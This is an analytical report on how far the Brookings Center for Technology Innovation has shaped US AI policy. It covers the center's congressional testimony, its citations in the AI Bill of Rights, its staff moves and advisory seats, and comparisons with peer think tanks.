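# The influence and track record of the Brookings Center for Technology Innovation in US AI policy

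## What the Center is and how its influence can be judged

The Center for Technology Innovation (CTI) is the technology policy group of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that was founded in 1916 and took in about $106 million in 2025. CTI's scholars write about how governments should handle new technology, and much of that work now concerns artificial intelligence. Congress, the White House and federal agencies make federal AI policy, and a think tank can only offer them arguments and people. CTI's contributions of both are easy to document, but their effects are much harder to show.

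Brookings launched the center on June 25, 2010, inside its Governance Studies program, with the political scientist Darrell West as founding director. The launch announcement from Brookings (2010) lists broadband, public sector innovation, privacy and cybersecurity, digital media, health information technology and virtual education as research areas, but not AI. AI also has no heading among the focus areas in Brookings' *About the Center for Technology Innovation*, which include cloud computing and electronic textbooks, so that page is a poor guide to what the center does today. The page does state the center's purpose, which is to produce research "that affects public debate and policymaking" and to brief policymakers. Since the center set out to have influence, it is fair to judge it on that basis.

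West still ran the center in February 2019. Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist who was then a fellow there, has since succeeded him. Her Brookings biography, *Nicol Turner Lee*, describes research on technology and social justice, including the AI Equity Lab, a project on discrimination by AI systems that she launched in 2023. West remains a senior fellow, and his Brookings page, *Darrell M. West*, lists his current subjects as AI, robotics and the future of work. Three other regular authors came from government or industry. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, Cameron Kerry was general counsel of the Commerce Department, and Mark MacCarthy worked on public policy for a software trade association. All five appear among the recent publications and press mentions on the center's front page, which Brookings updated in early December 2026. Alex Engler, who wrote on AI regulation,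 has left.

CTI publishes reports and op-eds, holds public events, and runs a blog and a podcast, both called TechTank. Brookings states in its publications that the conclusions are the authors' alone and do not reflect the views of the institution or its other scholars. Strictly speaking, CTI therefore has no position on AI for Congress to adopt, and crediting it with influence means crediting a handful of individuals, such as Turner Lee, West or Kerry, for positions they have taken.

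### Other Brookings groups that work on AI

Several other parts of Brookings also work on AI. The institution-wide Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative connects the work of different centers. Its Brookings page lists seven, including CTI, the Center for Regulation and Markets, the John L. Thornton China Center, and a security and technology center named after Strobe Talbott, a former Brookings president. Brookings Metro, which studies cities and regional economies, is not listed, though its scholars work on AI too.

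The groups mix in practice. At Brookings' 2019 event *Smart Cities and Artificial Intelligence*, West moderated a panel of Turner Lee, Adie Tomer of the metropolitan program and an Intel vice president.

Mark Muro's Senate testimony is an example of Brookings work on AI that could be wrongly credited to CTI. Muro, a senior fellow at Brookings Metro, told a Senate subcommittee on science and manufacturing that Congress should build a national platform for AI adoption. According to Brookings' *How the U.S. can maintain its edge in AI* (2026), his five-part plan covered research money, support for emerging regional AI clusters, talent, infrastructure, and security for workers displaced by AI. The summary is from March 2026 but dates the hearing to March 2025, apparently by mistake. It identifies him only as "Senior Fellow Mark Muro", without naming his program, so anyone who counts all Brookings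 testimony on AI as CTI's would credit CTI with a Senate appearance it had no part in.

### Donors and independence

Corporate money has brought Brookings repeated criticism. In August 2016 the New York Times ran two articles arguing that think tanks, Brookings prominent among them, had blurred the line between research and lobbying for their corporate donors. The evidence came mostly from internal documents of the metropolitan program, not from CTI. Strobe Talbott, then president of Brookings, replied in *New York Times Allegations and Response* (Talbott, 2016) that Brookings does not lobby Congress and that donors do not choose the topics, scholars, methods or conclusions. He said Brookings policy required it to name the source of every donation in its annual report and on its website.

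Talbott also conceded that a 2014 agreement with the property developer Lennar contained "inappropriate" language, because it gave the impression that scholars would publicly validate a Lennar project in return for funding. He said Brookings should also have disclosed the relationship at events where its scholars appeared alongside Lennar executives. Brookings had tightened its rules in 2015, he said, before the reporters came to see it. He mentioned two technology companies, Microsoft and Hitachi, as funders of Brookings, and cited outside lawyers and auditors who had found the tax reporting of such payments proper, though that finding doesn't settle whether money shapes research.

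The case that directly involves CTI concerns Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. CTI's October 2017 report *Benefits and Best Practices of Safe City Innovation* (West and Bernstein, 2017) scored 17 cities on a 120-point scale for their use of technology in policing and public safety. Cities earned points for video surveillance and predictive analytics. Singapore got all 120 points, and Abuja came last with 68. The report discloses on an opening page that Huawei supported it.

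That disclosure is proper but limited. The report also contains a case study of police communications in Lijiang, China, and Nairobi, neither of which is among the 17 ranked cities. West and Bernstein praise the wireless command systems in both places and repeat a Lijiang police estimate that accidents fell by half. They attribute their material to "a research report" and to "analysts", but the links on that page lead to a Huawei brochure of customer success stories. They never name Huawei in the case study, and they omit it from their table of firms that sell public safety technology.

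The report came out at Huawei's Asia Pacific Innovation Day in Kuala Lumpur. Huawei's press release, *Brookings Institution releases report ranking global cities on public safety innovation* (2017), includes remarks by West and by a Huawei executive who hoped the findings would push governments to invest. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a later paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, compares Huawei's claims for these systems with public records. For Kenya, Huawei claimed a 46% fall in crime in 2015, but the paper cites police statistics that show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. This suggests that Huawei's brochures needed checking, though it doesn't refute the CTI case study, which is about police efficiency and not crime rates in Nairobi.

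In 2018 the Washington Post reported that Brookings had accepted Huawei funding from 2012 to 2018. *The Think-Tank Dilemma*, a newspaper column by Funabashi (2019), put the donations at six figures. Brookings addresses such concerns in the 2017 report, beside the Huawei acknowledgment, where it says that its value lies in its "absolute commitment to quality, independence, and impact" and that the activities its donors support reflect this commitment. CTI's founding director and his co-author nevertheless repeated a sponsor's marketing claims without telling readers whose they were, which is a fault even without proof that Huawei dictated a finding. The episode predates Turner Lee's directorship and did not concern federal AI law.

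### Three peers

A record like CTI's means little without something to compare it to, and three other organizations are useful for this.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 and studies AI mainly as a national security issue. Its founding money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker long interested in the risks of advanced AI. CSET publishes analysis and briefs officials, and does not present itself as a lobby.

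The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is an advocacy group for civil rights and civil liberties in digital policy. It receives money from foundations and technology companies. It does research, but it also supports or opposes particular bills and rules. US tax law allows a charity of this kind to do a limited amount of lobbying.

Data & Society is a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automated systems. Microsoft helped it get started, and it relies heavily on foundation funding. It mainly does research, but its staff also make recommendations to policymakers.

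### What would count as influence

Claims that a think tank is influential tend to run together things that differ a lot in strength. It helps to put them on a ladder, weakest first:

1. **Presence.** A scholar testifies, joins a panel or briefs staff.
2. **Citation.** An official or a government document cites the scholar's work.
3. **Adoption.** A law, order or rule contains something the scholar proposed.
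4. **Difference.** The proposal went through, and would have failed without the scholar.

Presence is the easiest to count. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, uses the largest dataset of witnesses at congressional hearings. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorts them by employer into 18 types. Think tanks and universities together accounted for 8.45% of the witnesses, compared with about 25% for federal officials and almost 9% for corporations.

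The Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Foreign influence?* reports that think tanks supplied 6% of House witnesses between 2011 and 2018, including 177 in 2018. The share varies widely by subject. It was nearly one in four before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a later count by Responsible Statecraft (2021) found 237 of 622, or 38%, partly because it excluded government witnesses. These figures are base rates and don't measure CTI's own influence. But 177 witnesses a year is a small number for all think tanks and subjects combined, so even a few House appearances by one small center would be notable.

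CTI is hard to compare with CSET on such counts because CSET belongs to a university. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, where academics and technology executives were prominent among the witnesses. Its appendix lists Helen Toner of CSET under academia. A CTI scholar with much the same job would presumably be listed under think tanks.

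Invitations to testify also depend on things other than the quality of the work. The committee chair controls them, although the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses since 1970. Ban and colleagues found that committees call more witnesses from think tanks and universities when a hearing has no bill attached, and more from unions and trade associations when there is a bill to defend. Think tank witnesses also become more common under divided government, when the majority has less use for officials who answer to the other party's president. Frequent CTI testimony might therefore reflect who holds the White House. Because think tanks tend to testify before a bill is written, their scholars may have more room to shape it, but any influence they have may be harder to trace.

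Academic discipline also seems to matter. *New dataset reveals trends in social scientists' congressional testimony* (2020) summarizes a study of 15,506 testimonies by social scientists. The study found that economists testified more than four times as often as political scientists and more than ten times as often as sociologists. CTI's two directors have been a political scientist and a sociologist. The study also found that a growing share of testimony came from think tanks.

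One explanation for that growth is that Congress cut its own experts. E. J. Fagan, a political scientist, tracked witnesses from six party-aligned think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress. In LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*, he reports that their appearances jumped after Congress cut its analytical agencies in the mid-1990s, and that committees call them more on the issues where the parties disagree most. Brookings is not one of the six, so his results apply only loosely to CTI. Outside experts also don't automatically replace internal ones. Ban and colleagues found that after Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the committees that had relied most on internal expertise invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses.

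Being invited to testify also does not guarantee that legislators will listen. In *Scientists in Congress*, a newer paper on university and think tank witnesses, Ban, Park and You measure whether legislators engage with the analysis or grandstand, a difference that counting appearances does not capture.

Citation looks like stronger evidence, since someone had to find the work, but a citation to "Brookings" may owe as much to the name as to the paper. Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo, economists measuring media bias, examined congressional records from 1993 to 2002 and found that politicians and the media cited Brookings more than any other think tank. That was before CTI existed, but its scholars benefit from a reputation they did not have to build.

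The larger problem is that officials often cite research to support a choice they have already made. In *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, Grossmann introduces an interview with Fagan by describing the parties as relying on partisan think tanks for proposals and also for "the numbers and findings that justify them". From the outside, a footnote in a White House document looks the same whether a CTI paper changed someone's mind or a staffer needed a respectable source for a decision already made.

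Adoption can be seen when a proposal is specific enough. If a CTI author recommended that agencies carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of whom an automated system may harm, and a White House memo required one a year later, the proposal would have been adopted. Showing that CTI made the difference would require knowing what the memo would have said without that recommendation. If CDT, Data & Society and a dozen civil rights groups had asked for the same thing, the memo would probably have said much the same. Corporate donations make CTI's influence harder to isolate, because a company that pays for a report may also be pressing its case with officials directly.

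Proof that CTI or any other group changed a policy is rare, but some evidence is stronger than the rest. The case for influence is stronger if the proposal was unusual and no other group was making it, if the official text borrows its wording, or if drafts show that the provision appeared only after a briefing. The best evidence would be an account from someone who worked on the policy and has no reason to flatter CTI. Without such evidence, one can usually say only that CTI was among the groups that advocated the direction policy took.

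## Testimony to Congress and citations in government documents

Nicol Turner Lee testified about AI to House subcommittees at least three times between November 2023 and September 2025, a good record for such a small center. But Republicans chaired all three hearings, and she was the Democrats' only witness at the two most recent.

On November 14, 2023, two weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Turner Lee testified before the Energy and Commerce subcommittee on communications and technology. This was arguably her most useful audience, because Energy and Commerce is the House committee that would write a national data privacy law, which she has asked for at both of her later hearings. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing one. Her other two appearances were before an Oversight subcommittee, which mainly monitors the executive branch.

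### Defending Biden's order in 2024

Biden's order told dozens of agencies to act on AI. It also invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on military supply, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department and share their test results. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the Oversight subcommittee, thought this use of the act was illegal. Three witnesses at her hearing on March 21, 2024, were on her side: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. The hearing transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), identifies the fourth witness, Turner Lee, as the "minority witness".

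She argued that the order was well prepared and not an overreach, because it followed years of public consultation. She asked Congress to turn its contents into law and named two bills that she said had some bipartisan support, the National AI Commission Act and the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Neither became law in that Congress. Even if they had, CTI could have claimed little credit, because both bills existed before she endorsed them.

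The members split by party. Mace asked the panel a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether the country could trust the Commerce Department to keep companies' secrets from China and whether developers should have to hand over all their test results. Turner Lee said yes each time, the others said no or nearly so, and Mace told her she would be "the one dissenter this morning". The Democrats used their time to help her. Gerald Connolly, their senior member, invited her to rebut the charge of overreach. Ayanna Pressley asked how AI threatens people from marginalized groups, and Stephen Lynch asked about deepfakes and elections. When Pressley asked what Congress could strengthen, Turner Lee suggested guardrails on facial recognition short of a ban, a privacy law and protections for elections.

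Turner Lee came closest to claiming inside knowledge in an exchange with William Timmons, a Republican. Timmons asked who had written such a technical order. She said that "the American people" had, through all the activity leading up to it, and added that she had some insight into which stakeholders took part. Timmons pointed to the order's reporting threshold, a computing quantity of 10 to the 26th power, and replied that the American people had not written that. She may well have known the process better than he did, but she did not claim credit for any passage of the order for herself or for CTI.

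In her opening statement that morning, Mace cited Brookings against the order. She quoted John Villasenor, whom she introduced only as a Brookings fellow, for the warning that the required reports would amount to a "target list" for foreign adversaries. Connolly, in support of the order, read out praise for it from an earlier hearing and stressed that Republicans had picked those witnesses. Both members seem to have assumed that testimony is more persuasive when it goes against the side it is expected to help. By that standard, a Democratic witness defending a Democratic president's order was unlikely to persuade Republicans, and the transcript shows no sign that she did. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

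### Three requests in 2025

Turner Lee testified before the same subcommittee on September 17, 2025, again as the minority witness with Mace as chair. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) lists the other witnesses as Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, and Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation.

She made three requests:

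- **Responsible design and national governance.** This meant human oversight, disclosure and independent audits of automated decisions, along with a privacy law.
- **A better prepared workforce.** She warned that limits on immigration and cuts to university research would drive talent abroad.
- **Monitoring of what is still unknown about AI.** She wanted this alongside action on harms already visible, such as voice-cloning scams aimed at the elderly.

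Her emphasis had shifted since 2024, when she urged Congress to act "instead of having a patchwork of state laws". In 2025 she defended the states' freedom to experiment and criticized a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. The two positions are compatible, because she wanted federal protections in both years, and the moratorium would have removed state rules without adding federal protections. Congress had rejected the moratorium before the hearing, so her testimony there can't have caused the rejection.

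She also told the members she was skeptical of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, and of existential threats for the foreseeable future. Hammond expected much faster progress. Using figures from the evaluator METR, he said that within eight to 14 months AI agents might handle tasks that take a person a full eight-hour workday. His forecast has held up well. In November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. That doesn't settle the argument about general intelligence, but a legislator would have learned more from Hammond about what was coming.

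Shontel Brown of Ohio, by then the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Turner Lee about the AI Equity Lab by name, a small sign that a member of Congress knew of a CTI project. Turner Lee said she had sketched the idea on the back of a napkin after noticing how few sociologists were part of the discussion. Brown later sent her written questions.

The Republicans were somewhat friendlier than in 2024. John McGuire of Virginia asked whether hiring for the AI race should be "colorblind", and Turner Lee answered that the country needed the best people but also open doors in every community. When she urged caution about the environmental effects of data centers on disadvantaged communities, he said that he would not care about that and wanted to win. Eric Burlison of Missouri, who had used his question to her in 2024 to call Biden's order authoritarian, now agreed with her that AI would change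 jobs more than eliminate them. He also said that Congress should consider tighter control over personal data, saw her nodding, and let her make the case for a national privacy standard. However, he had reached that view before she spoke, and CTI is one of many groups that have asked for a federal privacy law. Fabrizio also wanted one, on behalf of more than 1,200 companies, but with preemption, meaning that it would override state laws.

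When Hammond mentioned a Senate bill to give American companies first refusal on AI chips bound for China, Mace asked whether the House had a version. When he mentioned a second bill, on verifying where chips end up, she asked who was sponsoring it. No Republican asked Turner Lee anything like that. Such questions don't prove influence either, but they are what one would expect from a chair who is thinking of acting on a witness's advice.

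A year later, Congress had still not passed general AI safeguards. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers passed some. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) described lawmakers as more willing to regulate AI development but warned that regulation might not come quickly.

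### How far a minority witness reaches

A witness invited by the minority party gets five minutes, a written statement in the record and a set of sympathetic questions. The Democrats who invited Turner Lee could not schedule a vote, and they mostly agreed with her already. Her testimony is therefore decent evidence that House Democrats valued her, but very poor evidence that the House as a whole did. The Democrats' choice still means something, because they had one seat to fill at each of this subcommittee's two hearings and chose her both times, 18 months apart and under different senior members.

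The value of that relationship depends on elections. Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). On any committee that changes hands, Democrats who used to choose one witness will choose most of them and decide which bills advance. The next two years will therefore be a better test of whether CTI's standing with Democrats can produce legislation. If it produces none, minority status will be a less convincing explanation.

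### Engler at the employment commission

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, invited Alex Engler, the former CTI scholar, to testify at a hearing on AI in hiring on January 31, 2023. Matthew Scherer of CDT also testified. Agencies can be a better audience than Congress for this kind of expertise because they can issue guidance without waiting for a bill.

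In May 2023 the EEOC did issue guidance on how employers could check whether software for selecting workers had a discriminatory effect under existing civil rights law. The guidance was not binding, and the commission removed it from its website in January 2025. The timing suggests that Engler may have had some influence, but the EEOC was already moving in this direction. It had published guidance on AI hiring tools and disability in May 2022, eight months before he spoke, and CDT and others were also pushing for action.

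### Peers before Congress

CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, had a better platform than Turner Lee. On June 22, 2023, he was one of five witnesses before the full House Science Committee, with the heads of RAND and the AI company Hugging Face, a venture capitalist and a Harvard fellow. He also answered written questions afterwards. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's founding director. The committee's printed record of the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), doesn't label any of the five as a minority witness. That may only reflect how the committee prints its witness lists, so it doesn't prove that Republicans invited Murdick.

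The setting mattered as much as the label, because members of the Science Committee had developed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and Murdick was talking to people with a record of passing AI law. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, opened by asking how Congress could support AI in the national interest, and spent much of his statement on China and the military uses of AI, which are CSET's subjects. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, agreed with most of this and added discrimination to a list of risks. A CSET witness could speak to both parties about subjects they agreed on, while the parties had already divided over Turner Lee's central subject, who is harmed by unfair AI.

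Helen Toner of CSET also testified in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, CDT's president, testified to the Senate homeland security committee in March 2023, when Democrats controlled the chamber. But none of these groups testifies regularly. CTI, CSET, CDT and Data & Society had no witnesses at a House Science subcommittee hearing on AI and discovery on December 1, 2026. The witnesses were the mathematician Terence Tao and the heads or founders of two life science firms and the group A11yVets, according to the House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026).

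### Who appears in the AI Bill of Rights

Footnotes in government documents are a different kind of evidence, because staff choose them without a party quota. The most useful document for comparing the four groups is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in 2022 by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It sets out five principles for protecting people from automated systems, covering safety, discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human alternative. OSTP states on an opening page that the Blueprint is non-binding and not government policy. The document has 115 endnotes and an appendix naming the people and groups OSTP consulted over a year.

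| Group | Endnotes with its work | On the list of groups OSTP met | Co-hosted a public panel | Answered the request on biometrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | 1 (note 50) | Yes | No | No |
| CDT | 3 (notes 45, 61 and 74) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data & Society | 1 (note 50) | Yes | No | Yes |
| CSET | 0 | No | No | No |

The only Brookings work cited is a May 2019 CTI report by Turner Lee, Paul Resnick and Genie Barton on detecting and reducing algorithmic bias. OSTP labels it a "Brookings Report" without mentioning the center. In note 50, OSTP lists it as one of four examples of how organizations might design the algorithmic impact assessments that OSTP wanted them to publish. The others are a 2021 report from Data & Society, a 2021 law journal article by Andrew Selbst and a 2018 report from the AI Now Institute.

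OSTP cites CTI's report alongside three other respectable works, but CTI has the weakest claim of the four to the idea. The AI Now report came out a year earlier, and all three of the other works have "algorithmic impact assessment" in their titles, while CTI's does not. OSTP introduces the list with "See, e.g.", which signals that the works are examples and that others might have served as well. The recommendation would have been the same without the Brookings reference.

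CDT's three citations, compared with CTI's one, concern test-monitoring software that discriminates against disabled students, the effect of workplace surveillance on workers' health, and surveillance technology that harms disabled people more generally. Scherer, who later testified beside Engler, wrote or co-wrote two of the cited works. OSTP used CDT's work to show that a problem exists and the CTI and Data & Society reports to show what a remedy might look like, so the CTI citation is closer to a policy proposal than any of CDT's.

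Small numbers like these also depend on how one counts. The Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington think tank, appears in two endnotes, which would put it ahead of Brookings, but both cite the same blog post about correcting errors on mail ballots. The New York Times appears in four, but that doesn't mean it shaped the Blueprint more than CDT did. OSTP needed documented cases, and the newspaper had reported them, such as a wrongful arrest after a bad facial recognition match.

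CSET's count of zero should be read with the same caution. OSTP wrote that national security and defense call for alternative safeguards, and so excluded most of what CSET studies. Counting citations in a document on export controls or military AI might well reverse the ranking.

OSTP's consultation lists include Brookings, misnamed "The Brookings Institute", among more than 50 business and civil society organizations that OSTP met. The lists also include CDT, Data & Society, Google, Meta and Microsoft. OSTP explains that some of these meetings were about ideas for the Blueprint and others only gave general context, but it does not say which were which or who attended. The entry therefore shows that someone from Brookings spoke with the White House, but not that the person was from CTI.

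OSTP's public panels had six co-hosts, including the Center for American Progress, New America and the Mozilla Foundation. Neither Brookings nor the three peers co-hosted, and no panelist was affiliated with any of them. When OSTP asked the public about biometric technology such as facial recognition, it received 130 responses, including ones from CDT and Data & Society but none from Brookings. Since anyone could respond, the absence reflects a choice by Brookings scholars rather than a judgment by OSTP. It suggests that the two peers put more effort into this particular opportunity.

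### The Commerce Department's report on accountability

The Blueprint is a single document from one office under one president, so it supports only limited conclusions. In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a longer study on the related question of how to hold the makers and users of AI systems accountable.

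NTIA asked for comments in April 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), the agency received more than 1,440, about 1,250 of them from individuals and about 175 from organizations, and an NTIA employee read every one. NTIA made eight recommendations, including guidelines for AI audits, standard disclosures about how systems work, and mandatory independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed.

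These overlap heavily with what Turner Lee asked Congress for 18 months later, when she called for disclosures and independent audits. The overlap alone does not show a connection, because many of the people who wrote to NTIA wanted the same things. Goodman lists independent evaluation and better disclosure under "significant commenter agreement". A footnote to any one group would therefore not show who had persuaded the agency.

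## Staff moves, advisory seats and press coverage

Footnotes don't show influence that comes through people. A scholar who takes a White House job can help write a policy, but the finished document won't cite the scholar's former think tank. CTI has one clear case, Alex Engler, while CSET has at least three, who rose to more senior positions.

### From CTI to the White House

Alex Engler was a CTI fellow, as Brookings' *Alex Engler* confirms. The best source for his later career is *Welcoming Our New Staff* (2025), from the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, where he is now executive director. Before joining the center, he was assistant director of AI policy at OSTP, then director for democracy and technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and defense policy.

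Neither biography gives dates for the White House jobs. Engler was still at Brookings in January 2023, when he testified to the EEOC. A staff list from OSTP (2023), correct as of October 2 that year, does not include him. He joined Penn in May 2025, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Introducing the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy*. If the staff list is complete, he held both White House jobs in the roughly 19 months between those last two dates.

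The timing limits what Engler could have shaped. The Blueprint, which he had criticized from outside, was already a year old. Biden signed his executive order four weeks after the date of the staff list, so Engler arrived either in the last weeks of drafting or after it had ended. He probably helped carry out the order.

According to SCTE's *Speaker Lineup*, a conference program, that was part of the job for Olivia Zhu, who held the same title around the order's first anniversary. Engler's own tasks remain unclear, so no particular rule or memo can be credited to him, let alone to CTI.

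CTI gave Engler a platform for writing about AI policy, which may well have helped him get the OSTP job, but he also had other qualifications. He had spent ten years as a data scientist, including in Congress and the District of Columbia's government. The EEOC's *Alex C. Engler* adds that he had worked on the European Union's AI Act in Berlin and Brussels.

Two other people who worked both at Brookings and on technology in the White House could be mistaken for CTI alumni, but neither biography mentions the center. Tarun Chhabra ran a Brookings project on international order and strategy, according to CFR's *Tarun Chhabra*. Jen Berlin was a Brookings vice president who helped set up the institution-wide AI initiative, and she also served in the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to CSIS's *Jen Berlin*. The record of CTI alumni in government is therefore thin, with only one clear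 case, though there may be others.

### Former officials at CTI

More people have moved from government to CTI than from CTI to government. Besides Wheeler and Kerry, CTI publishes work by Bill Baer, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. All three held their government posts under President Obama.

Hiring former officials gives a think tank a different kind of access from placing its staff in office. Someone in office can draft text, sit in meetings and get a clause removed, but works for the president and may have to defend policies the think tank dislikes. As a former official, Wheeler can't do those things for CTI, but he knows how a regulator makes decisions, has some old colleagues who will take his calls, and is free to say in public what he thinks.

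That kind of access fades over time. Obama left office in January 2017, and many of the people these three worked with have since moved on. Their contacts are also presumably less useful under a Republican president. When the Trump administration issued a National Policy Framework on AI, Wheeler and Baer responded with an article, as any outside critic could. Wheeler, as a former FCC chairman, would probably get a hearing from Democrats without a Brookings title, so CTI can't take full credit for his access.

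### CSET in the Biden White House

CSET announced that its founding director, Jason Matheny, had joined the Biden administration as OSTP's deputy director for national security and the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security. Chhabra, by then a CSET senior fellow, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. The third was Ben Buchanan, who had directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. He was on the October 2023 OSTP staff list, which does not include Engler, and by December 2024 he was the White House special advisor for AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

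Buchanan's work is also easier to connect to a policy than Engler's. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling him "one of the key architects" of Biden's effort to restrict chip exports. Nothing comparable is known about Engler. The restrictions might still have gone ahead without Buchanan, since competition with China already had strong support in both parties.

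The Examiner's article mainly criticizes how Buchanan got to the White House. Matheny, who held his White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, brought him in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Open Philanthropy's main donors were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2021, Moskovitz was a major investor in the AI company Anthropic, which urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the chip controls.

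Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had raised the same worry in letters to agencies in 2024. He named Moskovitz and argued that borrowed AI staff might be serving their organizations' funders rather than the public.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET did not mean the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views, because donors often pick people who already agree with them.

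The evidence for a corrupt bargain is weak. The government covered Buchanan's pay, so CSET's donors did not pay for his time. Anthropic's letter came years after he entered the White House, and it is evidence that the company liked the policy but not that it had ordered it. Still, some of the people involved have worked for the same few organizations. CSET's Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and Chhabra later worked for Anthropic, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks officials' ties to industry. Someone who believes Buchanan entirely could still be uneasy that one donor held a stake in an AI company while funding the former employer of several officials who made AI policy. Moskovitz seems to have seen the problem, since in 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

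The rule against advocacy in CSET's *Funding Policy* is reasonable for the center's publications, but it can't resolve concerns about people on loan to the White House, whose job is to make policy. CTI has largely avoided such criticism, partly because so few of its people have been in roles that would attract it.

### Seats on advisory boards

Turner Lee's most prominent government appointment was to the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Biden's order had called for the board, and Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas chose its members. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reproduces the April 26, 2024 announcement, which names all 22 members. Thirteen were company executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA.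 Three were public officials. The other six, including Turner Lee and Alexandra Reeve Givens of CDT, came from universities, civil rights groups and other nonprofits.

The board's job was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and transport. Under its official notice (DHS, 2024), it could only offer information and recommendations. Mayorkas planned quarterly meetings, starting in May.

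In November 2024, nine days after the presidential election, DHS and the board published a Roles and Responsibilities Framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It sets out what cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government should each do. According to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, DHS wrote it because the board had found that these groups needed clear guidance. The law firm Alston & Bird described the recommendations as voluntary and meant to complement earlier documents, including the Blueprint.

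So the board did produce something, and Turner Lee was one of 22 people who could have influenced it. The public record does not show which contributions were hers, Givens's or the executives'. Turner Lee and Givens may have been responsible for the inclusion of civil society, but Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had the same reasons to ask for it.

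On January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, the board's members were dismissed in a letter that removed everyone from the department's advisory committees, citing the "misuse of resources", Reuters reported. Turner Lee had held her seat for less than nine months. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board and seven other bodies, effective March 7. This wasn't a judgment on Turner Lee or her colleagues, as the administration ended more than 100 advisory panels across the government, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

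Data & Society had a seat on a sturdier body, the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress had provided for in a 2020 law to advise the president on matters such as competitiveness, research and the workforce. Janet Haven, Data & Society's executive director, was one of the first 27 members, whom the U.S. Department of Commerce named in April 2022 after inviting public nominations. In Data & Society's *Janet Haven Appointed to the National AI Advisory Committee* (2022), she said she wanted to help build an "inclusive, equitable AI policy agenda", which is close to what Turner Lee argues for. No one from CTI, CSET or CDT was among the first 27 members or the four that the department added in September 2024.

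Haven's committee remained active after the change of president, at least for a while. On January 28, 2025, eight days after DHS dismissed its advisers, the committee approved a draft report on ten AI issues for Trump to pursue, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. Trump's staff may not have used the report, but the committee could still address the new administration.

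### Press coverage

CTI's front page has a running list of its scholars' press appearances and awards. The versions Brookings posted in June 2026 and early December together list 11 different media items, not counting awards. CTI chose these items, so they show its press coverage at its best and can't show how often reporters call.

| Subject | A CTI scholar commented or appeared | The outlet used CTI research or writing |
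|---|---|---|
| Data centers | New York Times, NPR, Fortune | Government Technology |
| AI regulation and government use of AI | Government Technology | Forbes, Inside AI Policy, Tech Policy Press |
| AI and elections | NOTUS | None |
| Children's mental health | Axios Live | None |
| Technology leaders at the G7 summit | CNBC | None |

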